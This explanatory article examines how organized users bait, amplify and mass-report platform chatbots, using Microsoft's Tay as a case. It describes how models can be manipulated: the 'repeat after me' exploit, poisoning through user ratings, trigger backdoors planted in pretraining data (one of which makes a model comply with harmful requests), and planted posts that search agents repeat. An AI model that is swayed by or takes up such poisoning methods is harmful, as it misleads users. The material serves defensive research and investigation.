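# Telling real chatbot failures from manufactured ones when organized users bait, amplify and mass-report

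## How public reaction reaches a chatbot

A platform chatbot is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) with its own account on a social platform, where other users can see its replies. Anyone can provoke it and share or report what it writes. Its developer watches the reaction and uses some of it to change the model. A correction signal is any evidence of public reaction that a developer or a training process uses in this way. Much of this evidence is valuable because users find faults that no test team thought to look for. But people who dislike the chatbot, its developer or its answers can also organize campaigns. The developer then has to work out whether the reaction comes from a fault in the model, a campaign, or both.

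The problem dates back to at least 2016. Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March that year and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had posted many racist and anti-Semitic messages.

### Tay

Microsoft aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24. In a description reproduced by Snopes (2016), the company said it had built Tay from public data and the work of a staff that included improvisational comedians. It also promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", which shaped how nearly everyone interpreted what followed.

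Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day's events on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy baiting mainstream targets. They trolled Tay more or less at random for almost six hours, which amused them but had no lasting effect that Thomas could find. Then, at about 16:50, a Twitter user accidentally discovered that if someone wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever that person wrote next. Five minutes later, instructions and a demonstration appeared on /pol/.

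The "repeat after me" command made a large difference. In one exchange in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, a user tries to draw an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay, which replies only that it does not comment on such issues. The user switches to "repeat after me" and the refusals stop. Other users gave Tay Hitler's face, exploiting a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and wrote a caption over it.

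Microsoft deleted many of the tweets and, according to Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, blocked users who had prompted them. In its first statement, carried by DW, the company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, again described a coordinated attack but conceded that the company had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack" (Fortune, 2016). PCWorld noted that Lee did not explain how the attack had worked. Tay came back online a week after the shutdown, and Microsoft soon had to take it down again.

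flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a post by the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer, makes the most confident case that Tay was repeating its tormentors rather than learning from them. Ottenheimer looked at tens of thousands of tweets and found that users had dictated almost every objectionable one. Users then took screenshots of only Tay's reply, so readers saw the slur without the request for it. Thomas at first assumed that the dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and came back later in other conversations, but withdrew the claim in an update to the same post after searching for a case of such reuse and finding none.

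Many people still say that Tay learned from trolls. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) says Tay internalized some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. A case file from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, says the same and treats the affair as an attack on Tay's dataset. PromptRiskDB copies that file. The example usually cited is Tay's answer to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

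This is weak evidence of learning. As Thomas pointed out, the sentence looks like the ordinary output of a system built on a large body of text, in which Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism often occur together, with Gervais's name put in the wrong place. Tay might have written it before any trolls arrived. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) drew on a search of more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. The unprompted tweets were inconsistent. Within 15 hours, Tay had both called feminism a "cancer" and professed to love it. That is odd behavior for a bot that a campaign had successfully taught, though it does not rule out that Tay learned some of what users tried to teach it.

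The evidence that Tay merely repeated what users told it to say isn't conclusive either. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, report that Tay, like the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce from which Microsoft developed it, could store conversations and use them to rank possible replies, so abuse could have affected what it said later. Thomas acknowledged having no access to the code. Most of the tweets are gone, and Gizmodo warned at the time that the surviving screenshots might not all be authentic. A direct test would compare Tay's answers to the same neutral questions at launch and at shutdown, but only Microsoft had both versions. Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) called it "near-impossible" to determine exactly what had gone wrong, and from outside the company it still is. Users dictated many of the worst tweets, probably most of them. Tay may also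 have learned from users, but that is unproven.

The two accounts call for different repairs. If Tay only repeated what users wrote, Microsoft could have deleted one command and kept Tay running. If Tay had learned from it, deleting the command would not have undone the damage, and Microsoft would have had to restore an earlier version or retrain Tay.

### Six channels

Public reaction can reach today's platform chatbots through six channels. Some of these change the model itself, while others change only its input. Developers publish little about their schedules, so the times below are rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

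| Channel | How fast it acts | How long the effect lasts | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thread and any retrieved posts | Seconds to minutes | Until the thread or the search results change; longer if the chatbot saves something to memory | Anyone who can post |
| Thumbs ratings | Weeks to months, at the next round of training | Until later training overrides it | Users of an interface that has the buttons |
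| Reports | Minutes to days | For good, if a moderator deletes the post; the model stays as it was unless staff change it | Any account on the platform |
| Likes and replies | Minutes for visibility; weeks or more if the developer trains on them | Hours or days for visibility; until later training for the model | Any account on the platform |
| Public posts that become training data | Months to years | The life of the model, and of later models if they train on the same data | Anyone who publishes, including people who never wrote to the chatbot |
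| Outcry that leads staff to edit the system prompt | Hours to days | Until staff edit it again | In practice, people with an audience, or a crowd large enough to get one |

The thread is the fastest channel because the chatbot reads it just before replying. On X, anyone can summon Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, by tagging it in a post. For *Asking Grok* (2026), Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs collected 169,137 such prompts and their replies from the spring of 2025. About 80% of the prompts were posted within an existing conversation, and the median reply arrived in 2.68 minutes. People who post earlier in a conversation help determine what Grok says, and so may people whose posts it finds by search. If Tay only repeated what users wrote, the trolls used this channel too. The conversation leaves the model unchanged, but it can affect later conversations if the chatbot stores something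 from it in memory. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers both manipulation through the thread and attacks that get a chatbot to store an instruction or preference.

Thumbs ratings, from the up and down buttons under an answer, feed preference tuning, which is training that makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. One click has no noticeable effect, but thousands pooled together can change how the model talks to every user, including those who never rated anything.

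A report goes to the platform's moderators or to the developer's staff. The person who files it may never have talked to the chatbot or seen the reply where it first appeared. The report joins a queue, and it changes the model only if someone reads the queue and decides there is a fault to fix, or if the developer turns reports into training examples.

Even a small number of likes and replies can matter, because most of what a platform chatbot writes gets little attention. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample got 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 38.8 likes per Grok reply in another sample, of more than a million tweets. The samples differ, but the gap between the median and the average suggests that a small number of replies get nearly all of the attention. A few dozen accounts acting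 together can make a reply stand out, and a developer who treats popularity as approval, or notoriety as a fault, will then hear about that reply and not the others.

Public posts are the slowest channel, and their effects are the hardest to undo. Developers train new models partly on text from the open web, which can include arguments about older models. Placing material there to change what a model does is data poisoning, and MITRE's *Poison Training Data* warns that the effect may stay hidden until a later input triggers it. Simpler systems that learn directly from users show the same persistence on a small scale. Thomas, in Exploring Possibility Space, quotes a developer whose hobby chatbot turned racist a day or two after going live. The developer used the logs to trace the behavior to one "particularly vitriolic person", but the bot still lapsed occasionally months later. This is an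 anecdote from a comment thread, but it describes what trolls supposedly did to Tay.

The last channel is the developer's staff, who respond to public pressure. They first edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before each conversation, because an edit takes effect everywhere at once and needs no training. xAI's staff did this within days of Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. In 2016, Microsoft's staff deleted tweets by its chatbot Tay, blocked users and shut Tay down. Nobody disputes that public outcry caused the shutdown, whatever Tay did or did not learn.

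### Baiting, amplification and mass reporting

Baiting means writing to a chatbot to make it say something that can be used against it or its developer. It rarely takes technical skill. Annotators reviewed the few Grok replies that a toxicity filter had flagged, and Migliarini and colleagues found two recurring patterns. Either the user had asked Grok to play a character, or the user had sworn at Grok and it had sworn back. One user asked Grok to translate a condolence message in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with added curse words, and Grok did. This was presumably a joke. The same request would be baiting if the user planned to crop out the instruction and post the reply, so its wording alone can't show which it is.

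Amplification is spreading a reply beyond the people who would otherwise have seen it, by liking it, reposting it or sharing a screenshot. It can be honest, but it becomes misleading when the screenshot leaves out what provoked the reply, as many screenshots of Tay's replies did.

Mass reporting means filing many reports together to get content or an account penalized, whether or not it breaks a rule. It is a form of brigading, in which members of a group act together on a target elsewhere by voting, replying or reporting. The record on Tay shows plenty of baiting and amplification but no sign of mass reporting, which was unnecessary because the tweets were bad enough without it.

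### Two questions that people merge

Microsoft said users had carried out a "coordinated attack" on Tay, and it also admitted a "critical oversight" in the product. Both explanations can be true, and in Tay's case both very likely were, but public argument over a chatbot scandal tends to treat them as mutually exclusive, as if proof of a campaign meant the product had no flaw.

Whether a chatbot's output was a failure is a separate question from whether the reaction to it was organized. A genuine failure breaks the developer's stated policy and either recurs on ordinary inputs or is forbidden regardless of the input. A manufactured failure is an apparent failure that somebody fabricated or falsely reported, or that organized provocation made to look common. A reaction is organized if its participants acted on a shared call or plan, though they may be real people with a true complaint.

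Organized and independent complaints both occur, whether or not the chatbot has failed. If a chatbot gives a dangerous dose for a common painkiller whenever anyone asks, and a patients' association urges its members to report it, the failure is genuine and the reaction is organized. The failure is just as genuine if strangers run into the same wrong dose and complain one by one, without any organization. A reaction can also be organized when the output has nothing wrong in it, as when a chatbot correctly states who won an election and a forum for the loser's supporters sends its members to report the answer as misinformation. And if a user asks for a villain's speech for a play, and people who see it out of context independently take offense, there is neither a failure nor a campaign.

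Tay's dictated tweets belong with the painkiller and the patients' association as genuine failures. Microsoft called the bot's output "reprehensible", which implies that it would not accept such output under any prompt, and by that standard the failure was real. The cropped screenshots gave the false impression that Tay had produced the statements unprompted.

### What a complaint count measures

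The two questions also get mixed up in arithmetic. Let C be the number of complaints a developer receives in some period:

C = N · p · r + K

N is the number of replies the chatbot posts, p is the share of those replies that are failures, r is the chance that someone reports a given failure, and K is the number of reports a campaign adds.

The filter flagged 0.09% of Grok's replies in Migliarini and colleagues' data. If p is 0.09%, a million replies contain 900 failures. If users report 1% of those, which seems plausible when few people other than the one who asked see a typical reply, the developer gets 9 ordinary reports. If a campaign files another 300, it accounts for 97% of the 309 reports in the queue. The 1% and the 300 are assumptions, but the result does not depend on their exact values. If users reported 10% of failures, the campaign would still supply 77% of the queue. At the original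 1%, a campaign of nine people filing one report each would supply half of it.

A developer who forgot about K and worked backward from the total would put the failure rate at about 3.1%, about 34 times the true rate.

Organized users can change the other terms too. Baiting produces extra failures, which raises p. Amplification raises r, because a failure is more likely to be reported when more people see it. A single screenshot can draw hundreds of reports, and r is then better read as the average number of reports per failure. A large K doesn't establish whether the complaint is true, since all 300 reports might describe one of the 900 real failures or a fabricated screenshot.

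## How few people it takes to change a model

A campaign can dominate a queue of reports because so few other people report anything. A small group has a similar advantage when a developer trains a model on users' ratings, because most ratings from other users are about other subjects and don't offset the group's.

A small group of users can shift what a model writes about one subject because other users are mostly rating answers about something else. In preference tuning, each rating slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Suppose 100 of 10,100 users favor the same false claim about a company's finances, while the rest rate things like recipes and code. The 100 ratings all push the model toward the claim, and the others barely affect what it writes about the company's finances. In an election, those 100 people would have 1% of the vote, and the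 other 10,000 could outvote them because everyone votes on the same question.

In rough terms, suppose that c coordinated ratings each make a claim more likely by an amount a, that h honest ratings of the same claim each make it less likely by the same amount, and that u ratings of unrelated things each shift it by about b, up or down at random. The total shift is then about

a · (c − h) ± b · √u

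The last term grows only with the square root of u because random shifts mostly cancel out. If b is a hundredth of a, 10,000 unrelated ratings shift the claim about as far as one coordinated rating, and in no particular direction. A million shift it about as far as ten. A large pool therefore offers little protection unless it includes people who happen to rate the same claim honestly (h), and on an obscure subject there may be none. This is a simplification, since in real training later nudges in one direction usually have less effect than the first ones.

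Researchers have known for some years that bad preference data can corrupt a model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr attacked the data used to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers to guide its training. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner et al., 2024) also tested the injection of poisoned preferences, and *PoisonBench* (Fu et al., 2024) is a benchmark for such attacks. These attackers had more access than an ordinary chatbot user, who writes only the question and then votes on the model's answers. They could typically write the answers too.

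### One user with prompts and votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked how much damage someone could do using only the prompts and votes that a chatbot's interface allows. A model seldom volunteers the false claim an attacker wants to reward, so the attacker gives it a true statement and a false one and tells it to pick between them at random. The attacker then upvotes the false statement when it appears and downvotes the true one.

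The prompt has to resemble the question that ordinary users will later ask, or the change will not carry over. The false answer has to come up often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not every time, because an upvote cannot make an answer more likely if it is already certain. Asking the model to choose randomly between two statements meets the last two conditions, and appending the target question to the prompt helps with the first. Hillel and colleagues checked that models comply with such requests. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of trials, and two smaller models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta, gave it in 47% and 68%. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check and did not train it.

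Most of their training runs used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a method of preference tuning that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. For each rated answer, training tries to reduce the quantity

1 − σ(f · β · (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. r is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and z measures how far the model has drifted overall. The constant β sets how strongly r and z affect the result, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Reducing the quantity means raising r for answers with a thumbs-up and lowering it for answers with a thumbs-down. The formula doesn't take into account who voted or whether the answer was true.

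The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, and the team cross-checked the results on Qwen. Each standard run had 2,000 training examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preferences that stood in for ordinary users. The team also simulated the attackers, assembling the prompts, answers and votes by script rather than collecting clicks from a live service.

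To find the upper limit of what preference tuning could do, the team first gave the attacker full access and placed false statements in the training data as direct answers to the target questions. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. This result is useful in itself because many people had assumed that preference tuning changes a model's tone and manners but not its factual knowledge.

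The effect was smaller when the attacker used only prompts and votes. One set of tests used the "wag", an animal the researchers had invented. The model chose between a statement describing wags as animals of the African jungle and a statement that no such animal exists. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% of the time after training on the random-choice prompts. The rate was 65% when the attacker also appended the target question.

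The test had two options, so a score of 51% is about chance. Before the attacks, the model reliably rejected the falsehood. The weaker attack left it with no preference, and the stronger one gave it a moderate preference for the falsehood. Either is a serious change for 200 ratings to produce, and it would be easy to miss because the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, stayed at around 60%.

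Hillel and colleagues also tested false financial news, including an invented story that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9% in a day. In the standard run, the model chose the false stories 80.7% of the time, against a baseline of 34%, which was high because small models tend to guess on such questions. The team then varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary data separately. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time. They conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. They hypothesize that this is because unrelated feedback doesn't counteract the poisoned feedback. The dilution result fits this hypothesis, but they did not directly measure how the feedback nudges the model.

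If a model gives the false statement between 43% and 68% of the time, an attacker needs roughly 150 to 230 prompts to collect one hundred upvotes. One patient person could write them in an afternoon. Twenty people could do it with about a dozen prompts each, and no single account would look unusually busy.

### Where the attack is weak

The attack mostly failed on open questions, such as what a wag is. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with 10% to 40% of them poisoned (at most 2,000), and the model went back to its original answers about both the invented animals and the financial news. False content appeared only in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, in 16% of answers. Few people ask a chatbot which of two statements is correct, so the 65% in the multiple-choice test is not an estimate of how many users would be told about wags.

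Insecure code was the exception. The team rewarded programs that connect to a website without checking its identity, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. After a standard run with 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is easier because the model can already write such code and training only has to make it more likely, whereas a false fact has to replace something the model has learned or add something new. If they are right, a group might find it easier to change a chatbot's tone, or how readily it insults people, than its account of the facts, since chatbots can already write insults. But the study did not test tone, so this extrapolates from one kind of code.

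The effect also shrank a great deal under DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a widely used method that trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. With the same prompts and the same 10% of poisoned data, the figures were 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 11% is the rate itself or the increase over the untrained model. Either、way, it is far below the 51% or 65% under KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the effects "comparable". The DPO runs show that the problem is not confined to one training method. Whether DPO is a defense remains untested, since the team tried only one configuration, and settings that suit KTO may suit DPO badly.

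It is hard to judge how far these results apply to commercial chatbots. The models tested were small by current standards. The study tested nothing below one poisoned example per hundred, and organized users' ratings could be a much smaller share of the millions a large company might collect. Companies may also discard suspicious ratings or limit what one account contributes, but most don't publish what they do. The results should worry developers who train directly on unfiltered thumbs ratings, and they give other developers a reason to test whether their systems are vulnerable.

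### Poisoned documents

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a collection of documents. Until recently, researchers usually described attacks on this stage by the share of the collection an attacker controlled, and even 0.1% of a large model's data is more text than anyone could practically write and plant.

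Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that what matters is the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger (a fixed string of characters), then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after the trigger. Here, the model was meant to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

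The team trained 72 models, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random starting points for each combination. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The poisoned models showed rises of more than 200.

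The pattern held in other settings. In one, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, so that a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. This matches the dilution result of Hillel and colleagues, but in a different kind of training and on a larger scale.

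A model processes training examples in batches and adjusts its parameters after each batch. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments toward the planted behavior. If so, poison works better when it is spread thinly through the data, as material posted all over the web would naturally be.

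Most organized groups, however, don't want a backdoor, which stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger. The trigger is a strange string with no competing uses in the clean data, so h in the formula above is zero by design. A group that wants a chatbot to give everyone a different answer about a politician or a company has to compete with everything else on the web about that subject, and 250 documents may be far too few.

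It is also unclear how long such poison lasts. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the realistic later training that turns a pretrained model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) that pretraining poison can survive clean later training, and more often in larger models. However, 2,500 poisoned documents produced their more complex planted behavior on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run.

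Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a tactic more realistic for a crowd, posting comments under other people's web pages. They estimated the chance that such a comment would reach a model's training data. Of about 182,000 pages from a large public web crawl, 3.4% had a recognizable comment section. In simulations, 72% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove low-quality or non-English pages. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13%.

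At that rate, poisoning 250 pages would take about 190,000 attempts, most of them on pages where nobody can comment. An attacker who skipped those pages would need about 6,300 comments, if the other two percentages held. Typing that many would be a lot of work for one person, but posting them would be very little work for a script or a large forum. Logins, moderators and spam filters would raise the number, but Graf and colleagues, who posted nothing on live sites, could not say by how much.

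They also tested what such comments do to a model, this time without a trigger. The planted texts favored one company over a rival, for instance Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this rose from 52.5% to 71.5% when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned. It still rose to 63.7% when only 0.001% was poisoned, or about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues contain a similar amount of text, but comments are short, so it would take something like 10,000 of them to reach that amount.

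The team then trained the models on clean examples of helpful answers, as any developer would before releasing an assistant, and most of the effect disappeared. The preference fell from 71.5% to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. Less than 15% of the shift remained in the two largest models, and about 40% remained in the smallest.

This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who found that larger models retained the effects of poisoning better, but the two teams planted different behaviors. A link between a particular trigger and a particular response can survive later training because nothing in that training concerns it. A mild general preference for one company over another appears whenever the model compares them, so later training that teaches balanced, careful answers may well remove it. Neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, the kind of change a campaign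 would usually want from planted text is also the kind that lasts the shortest time.

### Posts that the model reads before it replies

When a model searches the web before answering, one post can be enough to change its answer without any training, provided the search finds the post.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that break a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. They ran three open research systems on 176 questions across 11 topics. Of the pages the systems retrieved, 17% to 23% came from sites where users supply the content, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube. Despite the many searches, the same few pages kept coming back. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about product comparisons. An attacker doesn't need to guess what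 a user will ask if one popular thread turns up however the question is worded.

The attack adds a short recommendation to such a page. Zhang and colleagues altered the search results before they reached the agent and left the live web unchanged. In one example, they took the search snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas, and added 12 words praising a Mexican restaurant that doesn't exist. The agent's report then listed the fake restaurant alongside real ones and called it "highly recommended".

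Across topics, as few as 13 words planted on one page were enough to get a name into the agent's reports. The agent received the altered snippet in 57% to 76% of runs, and when it did, it mentioned the planted name in 38% to 51% of its reports. Multiplying these rates puts the overall rate somewhere between 22% and 39%. In tests where the agent read whole Reddit threads, the planted text made up at most 4% of what it read. The agent still mentioned the name in 30% to 53% of the runs in which that text reached it. In a test with 460 questions about risky supplements, poisoning one page led agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. Blocking all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

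The team could not test the attack on commercial systems without putting false material on the real web, so it is unknown how ChatGPT or Gemini would have responded. They did find that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's research reports pointed to user-written pages, which an attacker could also post. A chatbot that searches its own platform for posts is exposed in the same way, perhaps more so, since nearly everything it finds there comes from users.

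People are already trying this outside the laboratory. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that companies selling peptides spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence what ChatGPT and Google tell people. Other groups do it for fun or out of hostility to AI. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a running joke in a Reddit group that makes up news for AI systems to repeat.

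Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reported the answer on 25 June and blamed it partly on the group and partly on the AI, which had combined its sources badly. The supposed death was less than three weeks old, too recent for the story to be in the training data of the models DuckDuckGo was using, so it almost certainly came from search results. The answer appeared to have been corrected by August, according to Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*.

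Gray reports that the group had 46,000 followers, though it had existed only since January. That number is a poor guide to how many people the hoax needed, because most followers of a forum never post and neither report counts the posts that DuckDuckGo's AI drew on. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues suggest that a handful of people could have been enough.

### Manipulation or missing sources

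A campaign to spread a falsehood is not necessarily the reason a chatbot repeats it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites with links to the Kremlin, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard interpreted this as a deliberate attempt to "groom" language models by flooding the web with propaganda.

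*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Misinformation Review, disputes this. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Five percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited a Pravda site warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, and only four cited one in support of a false claim.

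The researchers asked about some broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and some very specific ones, with names and places that hardly anyone but Pravda had written about. Nearly all 34 citations came from the specific questions. The researchers argue that chatbots cite Pravda when good sources have published little or nothing on a subject, which they call a data void, and that successful grooming would have produced citations across all types of question.

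This is persuasive evidence against alarm. A user who asks an ordinary question about the war in Ukraine is unlikely to get a Pravda story, and NewsGuard's 33% came partly from obscure questions. But the study is small, as its authors acknowledge. Its 416 answers come from only 13 questions, all asked on a single day, and repeating a question shows only how consistently a chatbot answers it. A test of finished chatbots also cannot separate what a model learned in training from what it found by searching.

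The contrast between manipulation and data voids is less convincing. Anyone who invents a story creates a data void around it, because no reputable source has written about an event that didn't happen. Before June 2026, no newspaper had reason to state that Donald Trump did not have rabies. A propagandist who understood this would deliberately choose obscure subjects, which would produce exactly the pattern the authors found. They acknowledge in passing that people can create data voids. Their evidence is strong that the Pravda network hasn't changed what chatbots say in general, but it does little to show that the network can't place a story where nobody else is writing.

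The training experiments support the same conclusion. A data void on the web is the same situation as a pool of ratings in which h is zero, because both have a few consistent voices and no opposition. That lack of opposition would explain why 100 ratings were enough to shift a model's choice of financial news, and why 250 documents are enough to make a trigger string work if it appears nowhere else.

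Missing sources can't be the whole explanation, though. Austin has plenty of restaurant reviews, and the research agents still recommended the invented restaurant. The recommendation only added a name to a list, so the real reviews didn't contradict it. A planted claim seems to succeed when nothing contradicts it, either because the subject is obscure or because good sources have no reason to deny that kind of claim.

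The channels differ enormously in how many items a group needs and in how long the result lasts.

| Channel | Items needed | Persistence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, tested with multiple-choice questions | 100 to 200 poisoned ratings under KTO; much less effect under DPO | Unknown; later training may override it | Moderate. Hillel and colleagues used 7B models and simulated users |
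| Ratings, tested with open-ended questions | For false facts, up to 2,000 failed and 5,000 gave 16%; for insecure code, 200 gave 60% | Unknown | Weak for facts (one preliminary run); moderate for code |
| Pretraining documents that plant a trigger | 250 for gibberish; 2,500 barely worked for a more complex behavior | Months or years if it survives later training, which varies | Strong for simple triggers, from the 72 models of Souly and colleagues; weak for anything complex |
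| Public comments that plant a general preference | Roughly 10,000 in the training data, and far more posted | Mostly gone after ordinary later training in larger models | Moderate. Graf and colleagues used models of up to 1.3B parameters and simulated the posting |
| Posts that the model finds by searching | One, of about 13 words, if the search returns it | Until someone removes the post or the search results change | Strong for the open research agents of Zhang and colleagues; for commercial systems, news reports only |

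## Checking a reported failure without the provocation

A single screenshot can make a model look faulty, even if nobody has changed the model through the ratings, documents or posts it reads. A complaint usually reaches the developer as a picture of one reply with an explanation of what it proves, and either may be wrong. The developer can check both by keeping a record of everything the model read before it replied and running that record through the same version of the model again. The developer can rerun the original input or change one part, such as the post that provoked the reply, to test whether the chatbot fails without the provocation.

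### The procedure

The steps come in this order:

1. Find the reply in the server logs and check that the report shows all of it.
2. Save the model version, the system prompt, the thread and any text the chatbot retrieved.
3. Replay the saved input unchanged, many times, and count the failures.
4. Remove the provocation from the thread and replay.
5. Put the user's question in neutral wording as well, and replay again.
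6. Go back to the original input and remove one line of the system prompt at a time, replaying after each removal.
7. Compare the failure rates.

The logs come first because a screenshot is poor evidence. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser and take a screenshot of the result, and even an honest user may crop out the request, as many of Tay's users did. The logs contain the whole reply and the request that led to it. Outsiders often have only screenshots, because developers delete the worst posts. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) had to describe Grok's July 2025 posts partly from screenshots of ones that xAI had already taken down.

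Saving the input is urgent because the system prompt and search results soon change. Staff under pressure edit the prompt within hours, and after that they can't reproduce the failure unless someone kept the old version. A week after a scandal, a search on the same subject will find news stories about the scandal, and the chatbot may apologize for a remark it would otherwise have repeated. The saved record should also include anything else in the model's input, such as the user's profile or stored memories.

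A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a failure in one run and a harmless reply in the next. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of seeing no failure is 95% with one replay, about 36% with 20, and about 5% with 60. Investigators should write down what counts as a failure before reading any results, and graders shouldn't know which version of the input produced each reply.

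Steps 4 and 5 are separate because a provocation can be in the thread, in the question, or in both. The altered version has to keep the subject. If a user asks "what should we do about people like her?" and the developer deletes the post about her, the question no longer means anything, and a harmless reply proves nothing. Replacing the post with a plain one on the same subject makes a fairer comparison.

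Removing the system prompt's lines one by one is a form of ablation, which means taking out one component of a system to see what it contributes. If two lines have the same effect, removing either one changes little because the other is still there, so the developer may wrongly conclude that neither causes the failure. Removing related lines together solves this, as does starting from an empty prompt and adding lines back. Testing every combination is impractical, since a prompt of 20 lines has more than a million.

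### A worked example

Suppose a user complains that a chatbot called the people of one country thieves by nature, which the developer's policy forbids. The logs show that the reply is real and that it appeared under a post that described a burglary and insulted everyone from that country. The user had asked, "What is wrong with these people?" The developer replays each version of the input 200 times (all numbers here are invented).

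| Thread and question | System prompt | Failures in 200 runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Complete | 124 | 62% |
| Plain report of the burglary, original question | Complete | 46 | 23% |
| Plain report, neutral question | Complete | 8 | 4% |
| Original | Without "be witty" | 118 | 59% |
| Original | Without "match the tone of the thread" | 18 | 9% |
| Original | Without "keep answers short" | 120 | 60% |
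| Plain report, neutral question | Without "match the tone of the thread" | 0 | 0% |

With 200 runs each, two rates near 60% can easily differ by as much as 10 points by chance. The developer therefore can't detect any effect from the instructions about wit and length, but the instruction about tone had a large effect.

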